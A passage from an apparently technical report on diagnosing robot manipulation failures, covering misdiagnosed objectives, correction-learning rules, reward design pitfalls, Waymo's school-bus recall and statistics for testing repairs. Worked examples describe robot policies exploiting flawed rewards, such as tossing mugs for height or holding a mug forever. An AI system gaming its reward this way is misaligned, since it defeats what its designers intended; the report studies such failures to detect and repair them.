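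The studies by Das and colleagues also rule out a wrong objective from the start, because they assume that the plan is sound and that something in the robot or its surroundings kept the robot from carrying it out. In the 2020 study, participants first watched three successful runs so that they would know the plan worked. They had little reason to conclude that the robot had been trying to do the wrong thing, and none of the explanations suggested it.

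The researchers also knew the cause of every failure because they had simulated it. A network they trained in 2020 to choose the explanation from the robot's state was right 89.7 per cent of the time. A fluent explanation may also be made up, for example when a network learns to imitate the reasons onlookers would give, so an engineer has to check it against the robot's record.

### Objective against grip

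Direct evidence on whether people can tell a wrong objective from a bad grip is very thin. None of these studies showed people both faults and asked which one had occurred. Peng, Ho and colleagues came closest with their "what" and "how" failures, but their "what" failures are goals that the policy inferred wrongly, which excludes a badly written reward. Kwon and colleagues asked about goals and causes, but every robot in their study had the right goal. Van der Woerdt and Haselager staged a slip and a deliberate throw, but asked about blame and agency. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) had 326 people watch a robot arm make slips, mistakes and lapses while trying to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Slips and mistakes come close to the two faults, but the study measured how reliable the robot seemed. A person steered the arm in every video, so none of the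 failures came from a policy with a wrong objective.

Without such a study, the best approach is to work out what each explanation would show. The table does this for two of the broken mugs in the first section. One broke because the robot's finger pads had worn smooth, and the other because the robot was rewarded for height and so tossed the mug.

| Explanation | Worn finger pads | Reward for height |
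|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The mug and the shelf are visible | The mug and the shelf are visible |
| Counterfactual demonstration | No change of colour or shape stops the slipping | No change of colour or shape stops the tossing |
| Expressive motion | The method doesn't cover grasping | The reward registers success, so nothing triggers the motion |
| Spoken reason | The mug slipped, if the software can detect a slip | None, because the reward registers success |

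Only the spoken reason differs between the two faults, and it differs because it leaves the tossing robot's failure unexplained. An owner would probably think the explanation system was broken.

Counterfactual demonstrations could separate the two causes with one extra run, in which the engineer tests the policy in a simulator with the original scene and an undamaged gripper. The policy from the robot with worn pads places the mug correctly, while the policy from the tossing robot still tosses it. A simulator that misrepresents the real arm or camera could give the wrong answer, so the engineer should first confirm that it reproduces some of the robot's ordinary successes.

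Another option is to show people the robot's own score for the run. If the pads are worn but the reward is sound, a run that breaks the mug gets a low score. If the reward is for height, that run gets a high score, and a line beside the video such as "the reward counted this run as a success" would show that the objective is wrong. None of these studies gave people that information, and a policy trained only by imitation has no score to display.

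## How a wrong diagnosis misdirects the repair

A wrong diagnosis can make a robot worse, because the repair changes a part that was working. The risk is greatest when the robot learns from people while it works, since it may treat a person's reaction to a mechanical fault as information about what they want.

### A slipping grip that changes the objective

Suppose the mug robot carries mugs from a cupboard to a shelf, both 60 cm above the counter. Its finger pads have worn smooth, and it drops 6 mugs in every 20. A cereal box 30 cm tall stands on the counter along the way. The robot chooses its path by minimising

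cost = w × H + (6 − H)² / 2,

where H is the height of the mug in units of 10 cm. The second term is the cost of dipping below the straight line between cupboard and shelf. The weight w sets how strongly the robot avoids high paths, and it starts at 0. The cost is lowest at H = 6 − w, so the robot carries mugs at 60 cm. Neither the cost nor the robot's map of the kitchen includes the cereal box, which doesn't matter at that height.

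The robot also learns from pushes. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe the usual rule, which they take from a 2017 paper by Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues. When a person pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path smoothly around the push. It then compares the two paths on each *feature*, meaning each quantity that the cost adds up (here, H), and changes the weight:

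new weight = old weight − α × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path).

The step size α controls how much one push changes the weight. Let α be 1, and suppose the designer has fixed the weight on dipping, so only w can change.

After a mug breaks, the owner pushes the arm 20 cm lower on the next run so a dropped mug won't fall as far. H goes from 6 to 4, and the new weight is 0 − 1 × (4 − 6) = 2. The robot now plans to carry mugs at 40 cm. The pads are still smooth and another mug breaks, so the owner pushes the arm down another 20 cm. The weight becomes 2 − 1 × (2 − 4) = 4, and the planned height falls to 20 cm.

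| | Weight w | Planned height | Mugs dropped in 20 runs | Cereal box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any push | 0 | 60 cm | 6 | Mug passes 30 cm above it |
| After the first push | 2 | 40 cm | 6 | Mug passes 10 cm above it |
| After the second push | 4 | 20 cm | 6 | Mug hits it |

Each update would be correct if the owner wanted low paths, but the owner wanted unbroken mugs, and the original height was fine. Repeating the run with new pads before the first update would have shown that the height was not the problem. If the robot had followed each push only during that run and left its weights alone, it would still drop mugs but would not hit the box.

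Once the weights have changed, new pads would stop the robot from dropping mugs, but it would still carry them at 20 cm and hit the box. The engineer now has two faults to repair, one of which the learning rule introduced.

Adding a penalty for passing close to clutter might not prevent this, because the same rule can change the penalty's weight. If the owner is worried about a fall and gives a push that brings the mug closer to the box, the closeness feature could rise from 0 to 0.5. The penalty's weight would then drop from 1 to 0.5, making the robot more tolerant of clutter.

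Bobu and colleagues show a similar effect on a real arm. A person kept turning a cup upright, but the only feature the robot could learn about was the cup's distance from the table. The robot changed the weight it gave that distance, and its path began to oscillate.

### Learning less from a push that nothing explains

Their remedy is for the robot to estimate how well any objective it can represent explains a push, and to learn little when none does. The estimate compares the person's effort with the least effort that would have had the same effect:

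β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, k is the number of components in a push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. A person who wants the arm lower should push it straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the arm drops a little, they were probably trying to do something else.

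Suppose k = 3, λ = 0.1, and the push is a simple force. If the owner pushes down with 10 newtons where 9.5 would have done, β̂ = 3 / (0.2 × (100 − 90.25)), or about 1.5. If they push with 10 newtons, mostly sideways, and 2 would have produced the same drop in height, β̂ is about 0.16. Only the comparison between such values matters. To interpret them, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew and recorded which values of β̂ were typical of explained and unexplained pushes.

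From β̂ and the change in the features, the robot calculates a probability p that its objectives can explain the push, and multiplies the update by p:

new weight = old weight − α × p × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path).

With p = 1 this is the old rule. For the owner's first push, p = 0.95 would raise w to 1.9 and lower the path to 41 cm, while p = 0.05 would raise w to only 0.1 and leave the path at 59 cm. (In practice the software has to solve for the new weight numerically, because p depends on it.)

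Twelve people tested the method on a seven-joint arm that carried a cup to a table. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in two others. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the path they were supposed to teach, then corrected the arm by hand under both the old rule and the new one, without knowing how either worked.

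When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new rule left its path significantly closer to the intended one (p = 0.001), and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the rules did not differ significantly, but with only 12 participants, the study could have missed a small loss from the new rule. Ten of the 12 had a technical background.

This method would probably not help the mug robot. The owner pushes straight down, and the robot has a feature for height, so β̂ is high and the robot learns almost as much as before. The method detects preferences that the robot can't represent, but the robot can easily represent the owner's push and attributes it to the wrong cause. The method would help if the owner squeezed the gripper's fingers together instead, because no feature in the cost changes when the fingers close.

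Bobu and colleagues found the same weakness in a separate experiment with full demonstrations. They asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping a coffee cup away from their own bodies, a preference the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, all the robot's objectives fitted poorly and its confidence was low, as intended. From another, some paths that avoided the person also avoided a laptop on the table, which the robot did have a feature for. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

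Low confidence can also be a false alarm. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, whereas the path the robot rated best went down at once. A single demonstration therefore gave an unclear result, although all 12 together identified the right objective. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people behave. They tested it only on simple carrying tasks with a few features, and they have to calibrate some of its settings by hand.

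They suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask when its confidence is low. For the mug robot, evidence of a slip would be a better trigger, and force and gripper readings can provide it. If the robot recorded a slip on one run, it could ask about the grip before learning from a push on the next.

### When the person had no better option

The owner pushed the robot's arm lower because they couldn't tighten its grip. The learning rule assumes the owner was choosing among paths that all deliver the mug safely, so it treats the push as evidence that they like low paths.

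Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study mistakes of this kind. A *choice set* is the list of options a person could have chosen from. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and a shopper buys the one that is more expensive and has fewer peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

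Freedman and colleagues simulated a person choosing demonstrations in four small grid worlds, where the true reward penalised lava and delay. One robot learned with the correct choice set and another with a wrong one. The table shows how much less reward the second robot earned than the first, averaged over 24 cases per row. A negative number means the wrong choice set helped.

| Options the robot assumed, compared with the person's real ones | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
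|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Some extra | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.059 |

In every row, the mistake caused the robot no loss in at least half the cases. When the person could choose the best option, the average loss was close to zero. The results in the top two rows mirror each other because swapping the robot's list with the person's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that these losses and gains cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its swapped version.

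Serious harm occurred when the best option was missing from the person's list and some of the person's other options were missing from the robot's. The person's choice can then be the worst option on the robot's list. In one case, the simulated person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked both lava and long routes. The average of 2.059 is uncertain because one case lost 24.7, half the net total for that row.

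Another test used a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot lost 0.666 by assuming that the person had considered and rejected the safe route.

The mug robot has the problem shown in the bottom two rows. The best option, a firm grip at 60 cm, is on the robot's list but not the owner's. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, since the worst errors can occur when the list omits options the person has. A long list could limit the damage here but wouldn't prevent it, because the robot would still assume that the owner could have chosen a firm grip. Their experiments used randomly generated lists in toy worlds, so the sizes of the losses don't carry over to real robots.

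### Changing the reward to suit the learner

Designers can make a similar mistake when a robot fails to learn a task. The learning algorithm may be at fault, but it is often easier to change the reward until the algorithm succeeds. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published reward functions for self-driving how they designed them, and all eight groups that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until their algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards this way.

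*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023). The subtitle of the 2023 paper gives overfitting and invalid task specifications as two ways trial-and-error design goes wrong. A reward overfits when it works with the algorithm used to tune it but not with others.

Suppose the robot gets 10 points for putting a mug on the shelf, which ends the run. It almost never reaches the shelf by chance, so it learns nothing. The designer adds 0.5 points for every second the robot holds a mug in the air. The algorithm discounts rewards by 10 per cent for each second of delay, so holding the mug for ever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 points. Placing it is worth 10, so the robot learns to place it, and the designer concludes that the reward is right.

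A colleague then switches to an algorithm that discounts by only 1 per cent per second. Holding the mug for ever is now worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 points, so the robot stands at the shelf without letting go. The team will probably blame the new algorithm, since the reward worked before. By Ng's comparison, the fault would lie in the reward, because the robot that never lets go scores higher than a person who places the mug.

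A reward can produce different objectives depending on the discount rate, so anyone diagnosing a robot needs to know both the reward and the discount rate. Yet only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail fully described its reward, discount rate, time step and the conditions that ended a run.

Comparing the reward directly with what people want can reduce the dependence on a particular algorithm. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The metric could flag the mug reward before any training, provided someone ranks a robot that never lets go below one that places the mug. If people state their preferences inaccurately, the metric will be unreliable too.

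*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the robot treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training scenes, not as a complete statement of the goal. The robot then acts cautiously in new kinds of scene, where the reward may mislead it. This method addresses a change of scene, whereas the mug reward failed after a change of algorithm.

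### More practice at the wrong goal

The opposite mistake is to treat a wrong objective as poor execution and give the robot more practice. Suppose someone taught the robot to place mugs on a mark while steering it by a screen whose picture was shifted, so every demonstration ended 5 cm to the left of the mark. A run counts as a success if the mug lands within 4 cm of the mark. At first the robot's placements scatter with a standard deviation of 3 cm. The team concludes that the robot is clumsy and records more demonstrations with the same screen.

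| | Average landing point | Standard deviation | Successes (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 5 cm left | 3 cm | 37 |
| After more demonstrations | 5 cm left | 1 cm | 16 |
| After many more | 5 cm left | 0.5 cm | 2 |
| Original robot with the target corrected | On the mark | 3 cm | 82 |

These figures assume that the placements follow a normal distribution. The robot was succeeding partly by accident, because its clumsiness sometimes put the mug near the mark. As its skill improves, it loses those successes. A team that tracks only the success rate may decide that the new demonstrations were poor and collect more. A record of where the mugs landed would show that the robot was placing them more consistently around the wrong point.

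A rising success rate can hide the same error. After practising with a mislearned reward, Luo and colleagues' robot arm opened both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often.

Extra demonstrations help if they distinguish between the goals the robot might be pursuing. In Bobu and colleagues' experiment with the coffee cup and the laptop, adding the demonstrations that passed close to the laptop made the robot less confident that the laptop mattered, though it still slightly favoured that explanation. More demonstrations that happened to avoid both the person and the laptop would have strengthened the wrong conclusion. For the mug robot, a few demonstrations recorded by someone looking directly at the shelf would help more than hundreds recorded with the faulty screen.

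### Waymo's school-bus recall

A real case shows how hard it can be to judge a repair when the symptom comes back. In autumn 2025, driverless cars operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. The official record of the recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), contains Waymo's own account of the fault. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety.)

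Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Using this method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved out of the way. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying still for a school bus takes priority over clearing the way. The update also changed other behaviour around school buses.

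By this account, the trouble began with a change in prediction, but the repair that Waymo describes changed the order of the car's goals. That can be sensible, because the old order was arguably already wrong and did no harm until the new predictions exposed it. However, the form's field for the cause is blank.

Violations continued after the update. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Changing the order of the car's goals could not have prevented this, because the car was acting on false information about the bus. The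 NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 repair was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the regulator found that most of the incidents happened after the repair but has not yet determined their causes.

That finding alone doesn't show that the repair failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the repair covers most of a school year and the start of another. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars committed 12 violations a month before the repair and 3 a month afterwards. Two months at the old rate gives 24 violations and ten school months at the new rate gives 30, so most violations would come after the repair even though it had cut the monthly rate by three quarters. Investigators need to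 know how many school buses the cars met in each period and what caused each later violation. Until they know both, they can't treat the case as an example of a wrong diagnosis.

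## Choosing a repair and checking that it worked

The repairs that went wrong in the last section made lasting changes, such as altering the cost function or training a policy on faulty demonstrations. An engineer who doubts the diagnosis can start with a repair that is easy to switch off and leaves the policy's weights alone. The easiest is a sentence of advice from someone who watched the robot fail. Two studies from 2026 tested such advice on *frozen* policies, whose weights stay fixed. The advice often worked in one study, but in the other the robots did worse with it.

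### One sentence as a short push

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) began by sorting the failures of two VLA policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 90 simulated tabletop tasks outside the policies' training set. One annotator labelled every instruction that a policy failed at least once, which gave 133 instruction-policy pairs. The percentages below are shares of these instructions, not of failed runs.

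| Failure mode | What the robot does | OpenVLA-OFT (per cent) | π0.5 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the wrong object because it misreads a phrase such as "the middle bowl" | 47 | 50 |
| Perception failure | Takes the wrong object although the instruction names it directly | 25 | 22 |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right target but moves too far, too little or too weakly | 23 | 22 |
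| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5 | 7 |

These labels partly describe symptoms. Execution misalignment, for example, covers both a motor error and a misjudged position. But the labels are enough to choose among repairs, because the sentence in this study can change only how far, how hard and when the arm moves. The sentence reaches the arm in four steps.

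1. A person watches a failed run once and writes a sentence, such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds".
2. GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, turns each clause into an axis (a direction of movement, a rotation or the gripper), a sign, one of three size words and a time window.
3. The size word becomes a fraction w of the largest step that the arm's controller allows: 0.3 to 0.5 for "slightly", 0.5 to 0.8 for "more" and 0.8 to 1.0 for "much".
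4. During the window, the software adds w × φ(t) to each action from the policy, where φ(t) climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Outside the window, the policy acts alone.

Suppose the largest step is 1 cm, the arm takes ten steps a second, and "more" becomes 0.6. Since φ averages about a half, a one-second push lowers the gripper by 0.6 × 10 × 0.5 = 3 cm if the policy doesn't react to it. That could correct a grasp that was 3 cm too high. A push can't supply a missing target, such as "the other bowl", or a missing plan, such as the order of steps in folding a shirt. The same push is applied in every run, so it helps only if the error recurs with a similar size at a similar moment. Pushes recovered 9 of 10 failures when π0.5 had to put a bowl in a drawer, and did worst on closing a drawer, a task the policy failed differently each time.

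The researchers tested the pushes on π0.5 in simulation and on a real arm, whose base they had moved after training.

| Test | Successes without the push | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar tasks | 93.1 per cent | 96.3 per cent (65 of 139 failures recovered) |
| Simulation, new tasks | 27.1 per cent | 34.4 per cent (33 of 328 failures recovered) |
| Real arm, pick-and-place, familiar object (two conditions) | 10 of 30 in each | 30 of 30 in each |
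| Real arm, pick-and-place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Real arm, folding a shirt and stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

All 33 recoveries on new tasks came from four instructions. GPT-5 mini also watched the failures and wrote its own corrections, but it recovered none of the failures in up to ten attempts. Kwon and Ortega-Kral's team suggests that a person adds a sense of how large the miss was and when it happened. The team used a small model with a simple prompt, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

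There is less evidence than it appears from the table that a one-sentence correction fixes only errors of magnitude. The team wrote corrections only for tasks that its single annotator had labelled as execution misalignment, so the simulations never tested corrections for the other three failure modes. Only the two long tasks on the real arm tested this limit.

The simulated recoveries are also hard to interpret because the team reran only failed runs and had no *retry control*, a rerun of each failure with no repair. Some of the 65 and 33 recoveries may have been luck. When the team replayed one correction on all 50 runs of a microwave task, it recovered 5 of 9 failures but broke 8 of 41 successes, so the success rate fell from 82 to 76 per cent. The real-arm results are easier to interpret because the push ran on every trial. In the groups of ten that needed it, the policy alone had succeeded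 at most twice, so luck can't plausibly explain ten out of ten with the push.

### Correct advice that the robot could not use

Advice can also be added to the policy's instruction as text. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four simulated pick-and-place tasks. After each failure, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received the video and a timeline of the arm's movements, and wrote a sentence or two about how to move differently. The researchers watched 50 randomly chosen failures without knowing which policy had produced them. They judged that the advice identified the real cause in 44 and that the robot could physically have followed it in all 50.

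They reran every failure three ways from the same starting position. The first, a retry control, had no advice and a new random seed (the number that fixes the policy's random choices). The second had the advice, and the third had the opposite advice, such as moving left instead of right or gripping the other end of a spoon.

| Policies | Failed runs | Retry (per cent) | Advice (per cent) | Opposite advice (per cent) |
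|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general policies | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Two policies designed to follow instructions better | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

For the three general policies, correct advice cut the success rate by more than half compared with a retry, and did hardly better than the opposite advice. The new seed doesn't explain the gap, since advice did about as badly with the retry's seed. The extra text doesn't explain it either. Across all five policies, the success rate was 19.7 per cent with a neutral sentence telling the robot to follow the instruction and succeed, against 20.9 for a retry and 10.2 for the advice. The content of the advice seems to have disturbed the policies without guiding them.

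Park and colleagues suspect the training data. Robot datasets usually pair a whole demonstration with one instruction, so a policy can learn to use language only to identify the task. To test this, they trained the five kinds of policy on sentences that described each part of a movement, and trained controls on the original instructions alone. They compared the arm's path under each piece of advice with its path under the opposite advice. The newly trained policies moved in the advised direction in 84 per cent of cases and the controls in 53 per cent, while chance would give about 50 per cent.

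Yet the new policies recovered from only 12.1 per cent of their failures with advice and 14.4 per cent with a plain retry. Moving in the right direction was not enough, perhaps because the arm also has to move the right distance at the right time. A repair can therefore fail even when the diagnosis is correct, because the policy can't use the *channel*, the route by which the repair reaches it. An engineer who judged the diagnoses only by the reruns would have rejected most of the correct ones.

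Rewording the instruction can still fix a failure if someone searches for wording that works. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, generated 16 variations on a sequence of instructions for each task, ran them all on π0.5 and kept the best. They used these to train a language model that rewrites the instruction as the robot works. The rewriting helped on many tasks but harmed others, and no wording could produce some skills, such as pouring for a robot that had learned only to pick and place. A second model therefore predicted when to leave the instruction alone. In simulation it at first allowed rewriting in 38.9 per cent of the cases where rewriting did harm, and a stricter threshold cut this to 9.3 per cent. The search selects wording by its results, without diagnosing the failure, so an instruction that fixes a failure need not describe its cause.

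The push and the advice come from different experiments, so the 65 of 139 recoveries in the first can't be compared directly with the 12.8 per cent in the second. People wrote the pushes for failures already labelled as errors of magnitude, while a model wrote the advice for every kind of failure. The policies, tasks and simulators also differed, and only the advice study had a retry control.

### Failures and successes that change by chance

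Failed runs are a biased sample of what a robot can do, because the engineer selected them for having failed. If worn pads make the mug robot drop 6 mugs in 20 at random, it should succeed on about 4 of those 6 attempts when it repeats them with the same worn pads. So if it succeeds on 4 of the 6 with new pads, that is no evidence that the new pads helped.

In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be. They added a monitor to π0.5 that detects when the arm has stalled. A small network then moves the arm for 40 steps and returns control to the policy. They ran every starting position once with the correction and twice without it. The table gives the results for 972 pairs of runs on a task with a hammer.

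| Second run | Failures that became successes (per cent) | Successes that became failures (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43.2 | 36.8 |
| Correction | 63.5 | 29.1 |

With the correction, 63.5 per cent of failures became successes, but the control run indicates that about two thirds of these would probably have succeeded anyway. The last column shows that 29.1 per cent of successes became failures with the correction, fewer than with a plain rerun. The true gain was 13.5 percentage points, from a success rate of 54.0 per cent. On three other tasks, the researchers detected no gain.

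Whether a repair is worth using depends on how often the robot already succeeds. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, express the trade-off as

change in success rate = c × F − b × S,

where F and S are the shares of runs that failed and succeeded before the repair, c is the share of failures that the repair recovers, and b is the share of successes that it breaks. In one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for each failure. Breaking 1 per cent of those successes would outweigh recovering every failure. A repair for a robot that fails often can afford more breakage.

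For the microwave task, c = 5/9, F = 0.18, b = 8/41 and S = 0.82, so the success rate changes by 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06. The push may not have caused this loss. If chance alone decided each run, with an 82 per cent success rate, rerunning without the push would recover about 7 of the 9 failures and break about 7 of the 41 successes. The observed counts, 5 and 8, are close to these, so without a plain rerun as a control, we can't tell whether the push had any effect.

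### Repairs that work for the wrong reason

Even a real gain doesn't confirm the diagnosis. In the hammer task, Sheng and colleagues replaced both the monitor and the network with a script that waits for a fixed time and then moves the arm back to where it was 120 steps earlier. The script doesn't diagnose the failure, yet it produced a gain of 15.3 points, and the researchers detected no difference from the full system's 13.5. Pausing the arm didn't help, so the retreat itself seems to matter, but a retreat could help the robot recover from a bad grasp, a bad approach or a confused policy.

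Park and colleagues put an invisible barrier on one side of a carrot and, as a repair, told the robot which side was open. Some policies still completed the task, but in every success the gripper had passed over the barrier, so the instruction was not the reason they succeeded. Counting only the carrots that reached the plate would have made the instruction look effective.

The mug that lands 5 cm left of its mark can mislead in a similar way. If the engineer decides that the arm is miscalibrated and adds a 5 cm correction to the robot's right, the mug will land on the mark whether the arm was at fault or the policy had learned a target 5 cm off. Moving the base to the opposite side of the table distinguishes the two causes. Distances are in centimetres, positive to the right as seen from the original position.

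| Real cause | Before the push | With the push | With the push, from the opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm errs to its own left | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Target learned off, relative to the shelf | −5 | 0 | −10 |

A repair that cancels a symptom will pass any test that repeats the conditions in which the symptom appeared. But if the target was wrong, the repair doubles the error as soon as the robot works from the other side.

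### A protocol for testing a repair

The first check is whether the repair can make the kind of change the diagnosis calls for. A push can show the robot how far to move and new finger pads can add friction, but neither can change which mug the robot is trying to pick up. For advice or a push, the engineer can run the repair and its opposite from the same starting position and see whether the arm moves in opposite directions. Twenty pairs of runs are enough for a first answer. A robot that ignored the repair would move the advised way in 15 or more pairs only about 2 per cent of the time, while one that follows it 84 per cent of the time would reach 15 about nine times in ten. Failing this test rules out that way of delivering the repair but doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right.

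Before the trial, the engineer writes down what the repair should change and what it should leave alone. If worn pads are the cause, new pads should stop mugs slipping halfway to the shelf and should also help with other smooth objects. They shouldn't change which mug the robot picks, how high it carries the mug, or where a mug lands when it doesn't slip. If the drops stop but the robot now carries mugs lower, something else has changed. Predictions about a new condition, such as the far side of the table, are the most useful because the rival diagnoses predict different results there.

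Each failure should be rerun three ways: without the repair, with the repair, and with either an inverted or an irrelevant version of it, depending on the repair.

| Repair | Inverted or irrelevant version |
|---|---|
| Advice added to the instruction | The opposite advice, or a neutral sentence |
| A push on the arm | The same push in the opposite direction |
| New finger pads | Taking the old pads off and refitting them |
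| Camera recalibration | The same shift in the opposite direction |
| Fine-tuning after counterfactual feedback, or a reward updated from a person's corrections | The same amount of further training on the old data or reward |

Refitting the old pads would show that the real fault was a loose screw. On a physical robot, an inverted push can cause a collision, so a simulator or a neutral version is safer. The possible results are as follows.

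| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The repair beats both the retry and the inverted version | Good evidence that the content of the repair matters |
| The repair and the inverted version both beat the retry | Any disturbance helps, so the diagnosis has no support |
| The repair does no better than the retry | The diagnosis is wrong, the channel doesn't work, or the trial is too small |
| The repair does worse than the retry | The repair does harm and should come out, even if the diagnosis is right |

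The engineer should mix trials of all the conditions in one session. Sheng and colleagues ran the same policy with identical code from the same starting positions in eleven rounds, and its success rate varied by 14.5 points between rounds. A repair with no effect could seem to gain that much if it were tested on a different day from its control. A physical robot has no random seed to repeat, so the engineer has to restore the scene by hand, for example with tape marks on the table. Every condition should also have the same time limit, which includes time spent on a retreat or a push.

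A repair should be tested on new failures, because it tends to look best on the failures that inspired it. Landeg and Tambe chose their settings using some of their runs. For π0.5 on long tasks, the gain was 1.6 points over all runs but only 0.7 on the runs they had held out.

**Rerunning old successes with and without the repair shows whether the repair breaks them.** The reruns without it are needed because successes also turn into failures by chance. When a robot rarely fails, even a small rate of breakage can cancel the gain from a repair, so the test needs many reruns. If the robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the repair recovers half of its failures, the gain is 5 points, and breaking 5.6 per cent of the successes would cancel it. When n reruns show no breakage, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so the engineer would need at least 54 successes in a row to rule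 out that loss.

### How many reruns are enough

Robot trials are usually too small to show whether a repair worked. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, found 39 papers that reported the number of real trials per condition, most often 10. According to the survey, even with 20 trials per condition, a gap of 20 percentage points is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

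Suppose a plain retry rescues 28 per cent of failures, as with the three general policies, and the engineer hopes that the repair rescues 50 per cent. The usual formula for the number of reruns in each condition is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The constant 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.28, p₂ = 0.50 and p̄ = 0.39, the first term is 1.35 and the second 0.57. Squaring their sum gives 3.68, and dividing that by the squared difference between the rates, 0.22², gives 76 reruns in each condition. With only 20 reruns in each, the engineer would detect the improvement about three times in ten.

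| Success with the repair, against 28 per cent for a retry | Reruns needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 244 |
| 50 per cent | 76 |
| 70 per cent | 22 |
| 90 per cent | About 10 |

*Physical AI* (2026), another survey, gives about 356 trials per policy to distinguish a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one, and the same formula gives this figure. These counts assume independent trials. An engineer learns less from ten reruns from one starting position than from one rerun from each of ten positions.

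Rerunning the same failures under both conditions lets the engineer work with fewer of them. Only the failures on which the two reruns disagree carry information about the difference. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) gives the standard calculation for paired robot trials, called the exact McNemar test. If n failures gave different results and m is the smaller of the two counts, the chance of a split at least this uneven from a useless repair is

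p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Suppose a repair turned 8 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. That gives 2 × (1 + 10 + 45)/1024, or 0.11, so an even split of luck would produce such a result about one time in nine. To separate 28 from 50 per cent, an engineer needs about 79 failures if the two reruns of each are unrelated. If every failure that a retry rescues is also one that the repair rescues, about 34 will do.

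A robot that fails three times in ten needs about 264 runs to produce 79 failures. Rerunning each failure three ways adds 237 runs, and rerunning 79 old successes with and without the repair adds 158. At two minutes a run, the 659 runs take 22 hours. That is a lot of testing for a repair as small as new finger pads, but much less than the 21 days of training that the slowest policies in Zhang and colleagues' tests needed.

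There are two ways to shorten the trial. One is to stop early, but an engineer who checks an ordinary test after every batch and stops at the first good result will too often conclude that a repair worked when it didn't. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) offers a test designed for repeated checking, which ends sooner when the comparison is easy. The other is to record more than success or failure, as *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) recommends. If the repair is meant to remove a 5 cm offset and the landings scatter by 1 cm, measuring the landing positions will show within a few trials whether the offset has gone.
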